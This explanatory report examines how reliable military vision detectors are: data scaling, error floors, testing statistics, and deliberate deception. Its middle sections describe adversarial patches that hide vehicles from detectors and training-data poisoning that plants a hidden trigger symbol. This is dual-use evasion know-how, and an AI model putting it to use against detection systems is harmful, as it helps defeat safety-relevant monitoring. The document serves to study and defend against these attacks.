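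With s = 2, the exponent is 0.5 and each added nine takes 100 times as much data. The share of situations missing from the training data is about 0.7/√N, or 7% after 100 images, 0.7% after 10,000 and 0.07% after a million. To make failures a tenth as frequent, the training data must cover ten times as many types of situation. The rarest of these is a hundred times as rare as the rarest type covered before, so finding it takes a hundred times as many random images. With a heavier tail (s = 1.5), each nine takes 1,000 times as much data.

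*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this result more rigorously and also covers the case with no tail, in which all m types of situation are equally common. The error then falls as e^(−N/m), and each nine takes about 2.3 × m additional images. With 1,000 types, the second nine takes 2,300 images and the third another 2,300. Even a large number of types is therefore manageable if none is much rarer than the rest.

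Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, goes further and argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and only secondarily on the learner. However, he warns that three distinct mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a power law in test results does not prove that a long tail caused it.

The learner in this calculation is also much cruder than a neural network. It only memorises, whereas a network that has seen a tank from the front and the side may recognise it from an angle in between. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) extends Hutter's setting to data built from layers of shared rules, where learning one layer makes the next easier to learn. The error on such data can stay high for a while and then drop quickly. But a real network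 seldom learns enough from a single example. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that a network still gives an answer in regions where it has few examples, without warning the user that the answer is little more than a guess. The calculation is therefore a good guide to why rare things require so much data, but a poor guide to exactly how much a particular detector will need.

### Repairs that remove less and less

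Engineers usually look at what the system got wrong and add images to fix it. At 90% this tends to work well, because a few causes may account for most of the failures. If half of the missed tanks are under snow, one winter's worth of new pictures could nearly halve the miss rate.

Suppose that causes of failure also follow a tail with s = 2, and that each repair removes one cause, starting with the most common. The first repair eliminates 61% of all failures and the second 15%, but the tenth eliminates only 0.6%. Six repairs add one nine. The next nine takes about 60 repairs in total, and the one after that about 600. These numbers come from an assumed tail rather than a real project's records, but according to Novikov, studies of debugging and repair identified the mechanisms behind power-law curves before deep-learning researchers did.

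The real task is likely to be harder, because engineers can only repair failures they know about. A false alarm often leaves a record because somebody checked the detection and dismissed it, but a missed launcher leaves none unless a person happened to notice it or it later opened fire. Late repairs can also cause new errors, because retraining adjusts weights that the network uses for other objects too. A model that has just learned to find white tanks may begin to mistake snowdrifts for them. When the repair removes one failure in a thousand, even a small side effect can cancel out the improvement.

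### Images that cannot settle the question

A tank that fills only four or five pixels of a drone's image can look exactly like a van. If two objects produce the same image, the best a program can do is name the more likely one.

Suppose that 4% of a detector's images are ambiguous in this way, and that the vehicle in them is a van three times out of four. The best possible program answers "van" for all of these images and is wrong on a quarter of them, which is 1% of all images. It will never get past two nines, however many examples its developers collect. Statisticians call this unavoidable error the Bayes error. It adds a floor, F, to the power law, which becomes E = F + cN^(−a).

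An error floor increases the data a detector needs well before its error rate reaches the floor. With a floor F of 1% and an exponent a of 0.5, a detector that now errs 10% of the time needs 81 times as much data to reach 2% and 8,100 times as much to reach 1.1%. Without the floor, reaching 1.1% would take only about 83 times as much.

Measured error curves often have a floor. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* finds that a power law plus a constant fits its results better than a power law alone, and *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) describes image classification errors that level off towards a minimum. But a fitted floor can have several causes, including wrong labels in the test set and a network that is too small. NVIDIA's driving curve looked nearly flat at 8,192 hours of training data, but a network with a larger image encoder reached the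 same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so much of the apparent data limit was due to the smaller network.

Some of the error floor in satellite images probably comes from limited resolution. Wickrema and colleagues suggest that resolution may limit what a network can learn from such images. Theirs ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 metres per pixel, so a seven-metre tank would be about 23 pixels long in the sharpest and six in the coarsest. A sharper sensor would lower the floor, and so would waiting until a drone is closer, though the drone would then have less time to turn away from a mistake. More training images from the same camera at the same distance would not reduce these errors.

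### The march of nines

Driverless cars are the best-documented attempt to add several nines to the reliability of machine vision. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called the process a "march of nines" in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. This is an engineer's recollection, and he didn't say whether he was counting drives, miles or manoeuvres.

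*The March of Nines*, an essay on the writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, reports two versions of this folklore. Each added nine takes as much time and money as the last in one version, and ten times as much in the other.

Each nine can take the same amount of work even if a power law means that each needs a hundred times the data, because work need not grow in proportion to data. If E = cN^(−a), the number of nines rises with the logarithm of N, so a developer whose data grows by a fixed factor every year gains nines at a steady pace. With a = 0.5, gaining one nine every 20 to 30 months would require data to grow six- to sixteen-fold each year, if data were the only source of improvement. A carmaker might sustain roughly that growth for a while, since its customers do the driving and the same staff and software can sort much more video.

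Reliability can also improve without more data. The Technium argues that the next nine always requires a new method or a reorganisation, rather than more of the same. NVIDIA's switch to a larger network improved results as much as nearly tripling the driving data would have. If developers can keep finding improvements like that with roughly the same effort, each nine will take roughly the same effort too, but there is no guarantee that they will find the next one as quickly.

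Developers can also narrow a system's job so that it meets fewer rare situations. A taxi that stays within a few well-mapped cities is closer to Hutter's case of a limited number of types of situation, where each added nine takes a fixed amount of extra data. Developers can also have people handle the rare situations. Karpathy stressed that cars with nobody at the wheel rely on remote staff more than passengers might expect, saying "we haven't actually removed the person". The reliability achieved is then that of the car and its remote staff together.

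The safety record of these cars is encouraging but hard to interpret. The Technium says that cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, are 90% safer than human drivers, which would be one nine better. It also says that people cause an injury about once in a million miles, which would imply about once in ten million for Waymo. It gives no source for either number and says that the cars have not yet driven enough miles for a reliable comparison. Without their remote helpers, it adds, the cars would probably be less safe than human drivers. It reports that reaching this point took 16 years and about $25 billion, and says that full independence may take another decade and a similar sum.

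A good demonstration can come long before a reliable product. Karpathy took a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought the product was close. The video of a Chinese destroyer that officials showed General Caine is also a demonstration and deserves the same caution.

Patel raised a reasonable objection to using self-driving cars as a guide. He said developers spent much of that decade on basic perception, which large pretrained models now provide with little extra work. Karpathy wasn't fully persuaded, because he still sees many gaps in those models' understanding. If Patel is right, a developer of military vision can skip some of the early work, but the later nines may be no easier to reach because they depend on rare cases.

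### Ways to beat the power law

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that each added nine need not multiply the data required by the same factor. Random examples become less and less informative because most of them repeat what the network has already learned. The researchers therefore scored examples by difficulty, discarded the easy ones and trained on the rest. In their theory, if the scores are perfect and developers discard a larger share as their collection grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples they keep. In experiments on three standard image collections, the error fell faster than a power law.

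This result is significant, but it is less useful to anyone short of data, because it reduces only the number of examples used for training. Somebody still has to record the much larger pool they are chosen from. When the pool was small, keeping the hardest examples gave worse results than choosing at random, because the network never learned the basics. An armed force with a few hundred pictures of a new launcher should therefore keep the easy ones.

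The scores also have to be very good, because the theory predicts that with imperfect scores the curve eventually returns to a power law. On ImageNet, most of the scoring methods performed poorly, and the best ones allowed the researchers to drop about 20% of the pictures without losing accuracy. This is a useful saving on training costs, but a nine would need a saving closer to a hundredfold. A reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), argues that such methods generally fail once developers keep 30% of the data or less, which is where the large gains would have to come from.

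Searching for rare cases seems more promising than discarding common ones. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), that adding rare driving scenarios helped more than adding random ones. If collectors could order pictures of any type at the same price, they would not have to wait for rare types to turn up. The long-tail calculation suggests that, with s = 2, they would then need ten times as many pictures for each added nine, instead of a hundred times as many. The number still rises because there are ten times as many types to cover, and collectors would need to know that a type exists before they could order it.

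Pretraining can give a model a much better starting point. In one of Sorscher's experiments, a pretrained network fine-tuned on a well-chosen tenth of a small image collection did as well as one fine-tuned on all of it. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that performance on many common Western-centred tests had almost stopped improving at 100 billion examples, but performance on tests of cultural diversity kept improving because the extra data covered rarer concepts. They also found that filtering the data for quality could reduce its cultural diversity, so a developer who cleans up a collection may remove rare cases.

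It is less clear whether any of this changes the slope. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs did not, but they picked the best network size for each amount of data. NVIDIA's larger network improved faster than its smaller one when both had plenty of driving data, perhaps because the smaller one was running out of capacity. It would be unwise to treat 100 or 2,150 as fixed, or to plan a programme on the assumption that the amount of data needed will fall.

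### Why military data make the tail harder

Some military objects are too rare for developers to keep improving a model by collecting more examples. The area of China that Cannaday and colleagues searched for missile sites contained only 16 known ones. A developer who needs a hundred times as many can't get them by waiting, because further satellite passes give more pictures of the same 16 sites. Those pictures help a model handle changes in weather and season, but they help much less with sites that have a different layout.

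Labels are scarce as well. Wickrema and colleagues describe a shortage of labelled satellite images even for civilian use, so they generated labels automatically from OpenStreetMap, a public map. This works tolerably for fixed objects, although the map lacks detail in rural areas and is often older than the image. It can't label a launcher that arrived last night, so an expert has to do that and may not be certain what the image shows.

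Secrecy also limits how far organisations can pool the images that exist. Suppose ten organisations hold equal shares of the useful images and each trains its own model. Each will have about twice the error it could have had with pooled data if a = 0.3, and about three times if a = 0.5. Governments have good reasons not to share everything, since a picture can reveal what a satellite can see. But as a result, the rarest cases, which any one organisation may have met once or never, are missing from most training sets.

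Equipment also changes, so the collection goes out of date. If a force gathers 100,000 useful images a year and a fifth of its collection becomes obsolete each year, it will never have more than 500,000 useful images. Novikov's model has a similar limit. If a learner has a chance w of mastering a situation when it comes up and a chance u of losing one it had mastered, its success rate settles at w/(w+u), at least when all situations are equally common. A success rate of three nines requires losses to be about a thousand times less likely than gains. Road signs and pedestrians change slowly enough for a carmaker to hope to reach that ratio, but an army can repaint its vehicles or weld cages over their turrets in a week.

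## What happens when an enemy tries to deceive the system?

When an army welds cages over its turrets to stop drones, any effect on a vision model is accidental. But an enemy that knows it faces such a model can deliberately try to confuse it, and then the model's failure rate on natural images no longer predicts how often it will fail.

A detector's miss rate is an average over situations. If situation i accounts for a share pᵢ of all encounters with targets, and the detector misses a fraction mᵢ of the targets in it, the overall miss rate is the sum of all the pᵢmᵢ. Developers work to reduce the mᵢ, but the enemy controls many of the pᵢ because it decides where its vehicles stand and what covers them.

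Suppose a detector misses every launcher with a striped tarpaulin over the cab and finds all the others. If one launcher in 1,000 has such a tarpaulin in natural images, the detector's reliability on those images is 99.9%, or three nines. If the enemy discovers this weakness and puts striped tarpaulins on half of its launchers, the detector will miss that half without anyone tampering with the software. Even if only 30% of the launchers use a trick that works 30% of the time, the miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 9%, and reliability falls from three nines to one.

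Improving a detector's accuracy on natural images offers little protection against deliberate deception. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time can still fail in many rare ways, and an enemy needs to find and reproduce only one of them. Finding one is difficult because the enemy seldom learns which of its vehicles the software missed. But developers often start from public models, so the enemy can experiment on a similar one.

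### Decoys, camouflage and smoke

The oldest methods require no knowledge of the software. Smoke blocks the camera's view. Camouflage makes a target resemble its surroundings, which raises the miss rate. A decoy causes a false alarm, and the attacker may waste a missile on the decoy.

In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, and that the replicas had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had filmed the replicas and passed on their positions. The count came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in making the decoys sound effective. People were probably judging the drone video, so the episode isn't direct evidence about neural networks, but there is little reason to expect a network to do better. If a replica and a real launcher produce the same image, the resulting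 error is part of the Bayes error, which more training cannot remove. With two such replicas for every launcher, a detector that made no other mistakes would have a precision of one third.

Finding the inflatable tank in the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise counted as a success, but in a war, detecting such a decoy would be a false alarm.

An attacker can also make a weapon look harmless. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) describes how Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage in confirmed attacks and placed dummies on some of their uncrewed boats in place of a crew. A camera system that labels such a boat "fishing vessel" identifies the hull correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat the boat as harmless.

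### Patterns computed to mislead a model

An attacker with a copy of a trained network can keep its weights fixed and adjust the colours of a pattern until the network's confidence in detecting an object falls. Researchers call this pattern an adversarial patch. To a person, it may look like a garish poster on an obvious aeroplane. But if software sorts the footage and forwards only its detections, nobody will see an aeroplane that the software misses.

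Researchers from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and two universities tested whether specially designed patches could hide aeroplanes from a detector. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) digitally pasted the patches onto planes in about 850 aerial and satellite images. A patch covering 1% of the box around each plane lowered the detector's average precision to 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for a randomly coloured patch of the same size. A patch four times as large lowered it to 5.6%, but a randomly coloured patch of that size already lowered it to 52.3%. Patches beside the plane, or in muted colours, were much less effective. The researchers never printed a patch. They expected a real one to have a similar effect, but later experiments only partly support this.

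In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) fixed printed paper patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres to the roofs of three cars, then filmed the cars from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres. The detector's confidence fell by 25% to 85%, depending on the car and the conditions. In the car park, a patch reduced confidence by 79% for a blue car in the shade but by only 25% for a white car in the sun. Patterned strips on the ground around a car worked better than roof patches when the researchers added them to images digitally, but worse when they printed them.

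Weather has had a smaller effect on patches, though only in simulation. In the street scene, Du and colleagues' digital roof patches reduced the detector's confidence by 71% in clear images and by 62% after software added rain, snow, fog and similar effects. Woo and Lee (2026) ran similar digital tests in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Their detector's mean average precision was 56% on images without patches, 20% with random patches and 6% with computed ones. Simulated weather lowered precision to 34% on images without patches but barely changed it on those with computed patches, where it was 7%.

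Printed patches still fool detectors in newer tests. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) put them on car roofs in the same kind of street scene, and an unprotected detector's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.01. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the car would disappear from the display.

Distance appears to seriously limit how well vehicle decals can deceive computer vision. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, computed decals from colours they had measured on a real printer. In simulation, the decals' success rate was 69% from 19 to 30 metres, but under 4% from 50 to 63 metres, and zero when the camera's view was more than 60 degrees from vertical. They also photographed printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and detected no effect, but that test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate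 that the simulation had predicted. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%.

The number of pixels a patch covers explains much of this. At the image scale that Shrestha and colleagues designed for, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels across, and any detail finer than a pixel blurs into an average colour. In a satellite image with 0.3 metres per pixel, the same decal would be fewer than seven pixels across. Du and colleagues present their patches as a threat to satellite imagery, but their test from 60 metres is weak evidence for that. Altitude is only a rough guide to how much detail a camera captures, because a longer lens puts more pixels on the same patch. This may be why Du's patches worked at a height where Shrestha's mostly failed.

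The angle matters less if the pattern covers the whole target. A roof patch is invisible from the side, but patterned clothing evaded a person detector more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer (*AdvTiles*, 2026). However, many physical tests took place in conditions very different from a battlefield. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches worn by volunteers worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but from a small number of photographs of 18-centimetre models with the camouflage projected onto them. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used a 1:18 model car, and the camouflage was less effective in the real world than in the simulator.

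An attacker's success also depends on how much it knows about the model. Reifschneider tested 420 configurations of digital hull patches against detectors for shore cameras. The patches hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but in fewer when the attacker had less access to the model. No configuration made the detector relabel a hostile boat as harmless.

### Tampering with the training data

An enemy may also interfere before training is finished. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) distinguishes evasion attacks, which mislead a finished model, from poisoning attacks, which corrupt its training data or process. It also describes oracle attacks, in which someone queries a model to copy it or to extract information about its training data. An attacker could then use a stolen copy to compute adversarial patches.

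Poisoning is worrying because an ordinary test may not reveal it. Suppose a few hundred training pictures show tanks with a certain symbol on the roof, all labelled "lorry". The network may learn that the symbol means a lorry. If no test picture contains the symbol, measured accuracy will be normal, and the failure will appear only when the enemy paints the symbol on its tanks.

Military developers have some exposure to tampering with their training data. When suppliers retrained Maven's algorithms overnight in 2022, they had little time to inspect the new pictures. MITRE researchers took labels for satellite images from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit. Neither case involved any known tampering. The European Defence Agency recommends removing malicious samples from the data and using training methods that limit their influence. Both measures are sensible, but a filter that discards odd-looking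 images may also discard the only pictures of a rare launcher.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence against computed patterns is to train on them. In adversarial training, an algorithm takes a training image and searches for the permitted change that most increases the network's error. It then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer for the altered image, and repeats the process with other images. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

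max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), over all permitted changes δ,

where x is the image, y is its correct label, f is the network and L measures its error.

Adversarial training does not guarantee protection. The search for the most damaging change to an image is approximate, so an attacker with a better search may find a change that the training missed. The defence also depends on which kinds of change the developers allowed in training. A network trained to resist faint changes across a whole image may still fail when somebody puts a poster on a roof.

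Making a network resist attack also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Researchers often measure this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by about 3% of its range. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported a network that was right about 74% of the time under attack, a record at the time. On unaltered pictures it was right about 94% of the time, while the best ordinary networks exceed 99%. The network thus had about 0.6 nines under attack, and gaining that resistance lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by most of a nine. The Livermore team also projected that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%, however large the networks became.

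Object detectors are harder to protect. Wang and colleagues cite one form of adversarial training that reduced a detector's mean average precision on clean images by 36%. Their own attempt at adversarial training, with fewer than 1,000 training images, was unstable and gave poor results. They therefore developed a simpler method. During part of the training they blacked out everything except the cars, so the network could not rely on the background, and they put patches of random colours on the cars.

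The table gives the average confidence for real cars. The printed patches targeted the unprotected detector. In the last column, the attacker knew the defence and computed a new patch against it. The researchers tested this patch digitally.

| Detector | No patch | Printed patch | Patch computed against this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary training on the local scene | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
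| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

This is a large improvement for very little extra data, but it would not restore many nines. Confidence varied widely around the average of 0.75. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about one in seven would be below 0.5, the usual detection threshold, so the detector would still have less than one nine (90%) of reliability against the printed patch. The most effective variation of the informed attack that was tested lowered the average to 0.48. The defence also reduced the detector's confidence when there was motion blur and no patch, to 0.65 compared with 0.95 after ordinary training.

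### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. The best-known method is randomised smoothing. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common label as the answer. A small change to the original image can only slightly alter how many copies receive each label, so it cannot change the answer if one label leads by a wide margin.

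If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label's share of the votes is at least p, no change to the image smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. The program estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

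With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of about 1.73, about three times the largest change this guarantee covers. A printed patch changes hundreds of pixels, so it is far outside the guarantee.

Smoothing is also slow. Wang and colleagues call it impractical for detection because it requires thousands of runs per frame. At 1,000 runs per frame and 30 frames a second, a drone would have to run its detector 30,000 times a second. In their tests, smoothing lowered the average confidence on clean images only from 0.96 to 0.91, but a patch of random colours, without any computed attack, lowered it to 0.46.

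Other certificates address patches directly. One method classifies many strips of an image separately and counts each strip's label as a vote. If a patch can touch at most 20 of 100 strips, it can move at most 20 votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 40 votes is safe from any patch of that size. Each strip shows only part of the object, however, so the classifier makes more mistakes even when there is no attack. Certificates for detectors remain rare, and Wang and colleagues report that one of them, ObjectSeeker, fails against several patches or a large one.

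A certificate also guarantees only that small alterations will not change the network's answer, which may be wrong. If a network labels a wooden replica a launcher, a certificate can guarantee that it will still do so after any small alteration.

### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA, the US military research agency, started Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to find broader defences than existing methods, which protected only against specific, pre-defined attacks (DARPA, 2019). GARD's most visible products were a testbed, datasets and software for checking defences, which DARPA released to the public (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the agency had also passed defensive capabilities from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. No general solution seems to have followed.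 A year later, the European Defence Agency still concluded that no single defence covered every vulnerability and that defences could reduce a model's overall performance.

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to find out how serious the threat is. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have usually tested attacks under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and the risks to fielded systems remain largely unknown. The agency wants a standing red team, a group of friendly attackers, to try to defeat autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

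DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with four stages and experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) mentions two test vehicles, a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. These should be harder to deceive than a single camera, and DARPA tells the red team to consider effects on several sensors. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. If the 24 months began around then, the work will continue into early 2028. Some of the results may never become public, since a list of successful attacks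 would help an enemy.

### Do cheap decoys matter more?

The public record mostly supports the argument that armies should worry more about physical decoys and disguises than about computed patterns. Wooden launchers have reportedly drawn cruise missiles and disguised boats have struck ships, whereas computed patterns have no publicly documented success in combat. A replica also works without any knowledge of the model, and it can deceive the people who check the model's output. None of the computed patches in Reifschneider's results made a boat look harmless, which a plain physical disguise can do. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Hartnett and colleagues printed patches for overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat might be lower than previous work had suggested.

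However, the lack of combat cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful patch leaves no trace in the detector's output. The side that missed the vehicle might never learn why, and the side that hid it would have reason to keep quiet. Patches are also cheap. Du and colleagues used coated paper, which costs much less than a wooden launcher. A pattern may not need redesigning for every defence. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), one set of printed clothes defeated several protected person detectors. A patch's colours can catch a person's eye, but *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) proposes computed patterns that look much more like ordinary military camouflage.

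Whether decoys or printed patches are the greater danger depends on how the system is used. In a search of satellite images, decoys are the greater danger, because a full-size replica still looks like a launcher while a patch is only a few pixels wide. An attack drone eventually gets close enough for a patch to fill many pixels. If its software still has to recognise the target then, a patch could make it abandon a real tank in the last 30 metres. A simple tracker may be less affected, because it does not have to recognise the object. The risk also grows with the number of weapons that share a model, since a pattern that works against one may work against thousands.

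## How much testing would prove a given reliability?

When thousands of weapons share one vision model, a buyer has good reason to measure its failure rate before fielding it. The buyer can test the system in realistic conditions and count the failures, but measuring a low failure rate takes a great many trials because rare failures seldom appear in a short test.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a detector fails in a share p of its encounters with targets, and that encounters are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of p would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

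(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the tester needs about 3/p trials, and each added nine of reliability takes ten times as many trials.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Trials if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
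| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

A single failure therefore raises the number of trials required by more than half. The tester also has to choose the number of trials in advance. If a tester plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after one failure, a system that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Good systems often fail a test that requires 299 trials without a failure. A detector with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 99.9% has a 74% chance. A manufacturer therefore needs a true rate of roughly 99.9% to be fairly confident of demonstrating 99%.

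Live trials are also slow. A test range that could stage ten independent encounters a day would need a month to demonstrate 99% reliability, ten months for 99.9% and eight years for 99.99%, provided the system never failed.

### Why video frames don't count as trials

Counting every video frame as a separate trial can overstate a detector's reliability. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds. If those frames were independent trials, a detector that made no mistakes in them would have demonstrated 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence. But if trucks appear one at a time for ten seconds each, the video shows only ten trucks. If the detector succeeds or fails on all the nearly identical frames of a truck together, the test consists of ten trials, and ten successes demonstrate a success rate of only 74% at the same confidence.

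Even a weak correlation between the errors in an encounter's frames makes the frames worth far fewer independent trials than their number suggests. For estimating an average error rate, an encounter with m frames whose errors have a correlation of ρ is worth about m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. With 300 frames and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten trials.

Encounters can also depend on one another. If a unit films 300 vehicles on one clear afternoon, the test contains many vehicles but only one day's weather. To learn how often fog or low sun causes failures, testers have to spread the trials over many days and places.

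### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aerospace engineers faced this problem with flight computers. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 computers at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

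Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a possible shortcut in which programmers fix each bug as they find it and a statistical model extrapolates from the falling failure rate. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six recorded stages of repair. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs they studied, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

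The requirement itself is not extravagant. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a rate of one failure in a billion hours still means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They asked what a tester should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the tester starts with no knowledge of its reliability, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

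t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one. For the same chance of a billion more failure-free hours, a tester would first need to observe a billion. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

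Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars, counting each mile as a trial. American drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 fatalities if they were about as safe as human drivers, and the same fleet would need 400 years. Google's cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

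In an online exchange that included Ladkin (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), the safety researcher Phil Koopman called the RAND study dated because others have since explored the limits of such calculations. The arithmetic has not changed, though. A carmaker can at least collect the miles after it launches a service.

Many military uses need much lower reliability than a flight computer. If a buyer wants a terminal guidance system to succeed in 99% of attacks, the few hundred trials needed to show this are expensive but possible. A camera-based landing system needs reliability much closer to a flight computer's. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every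 case.

### Why retraining weakens earlier evidence

A test result applies only to the version tested. If engineers retrain the network afterwards, the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in ordinary software, where a bad repair can increase the failure rate without limit. To be confident that a repaired program is even as reliable as it was before the last failure, a tester needs to know that the repair introduced no new fault. They saw no way to get that confidence except by running the repaired program for a long time.

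Frequent updates limit what live testing can demonstrate. The 18th Airborne Corps updated Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles. Testers running ten trials a day would complete 900 before the next version arrived. If none failed, those trials would demonstrate a success rate of about 99.7%, but not 99.9%. Keeping the old version in service for longer would allow more testing, but would also leave known faults in the field.

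Testers can take a few minutes to run a new version of a model on recordings of earlier trials. This is a good way to find things that the old version recognised and the new one misses. A drone that steers itself still needs new trials, because a different decision early in the flight would have changed what the camera recorded afterwards.

Reusing recordings also makes them a less trustworthy test. Suppose developers try 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 99%. If the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one version completed 299 trials without a failure. The versions share a test set, so the real chance would be lower, but the version that passed might still be no better than the rest. A buyer can avoid this by keeping some recordings secret and using them only once.

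### The operational profile in war

These calculations all assume that testers draw their trials from the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of situation occurs in use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Such a prediction can be badly wrong for a vision model. Maven's accuracy, for example, collapsed when it moved from the desert to the Philippines.

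A detector's miss rate can depend heavily on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of vehicles on bare ground and 10% in snow. If 1% of the test encounters are in snow, it will miss about 0.2% of vehicles in the test. In a winter campaign with snow in 60% of encounters, it will miss about 6%, thirty times the test rate. More trials with the same share of snow would make the 0.2% estimate more precise, but no closer to the winter rate.

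The operational profile is the weakest premise in a claim about military reliability. A carmaker can measure its operational profile by recording ordinary traffic, but an army cannot record a war that has not started, and it may not know which continent the war will be on. Once fighting begins, the enemy will move towards situations the system handles badly. The system's own side may also change the profile, since a commander who finds that the system works by day will want to use it at night.

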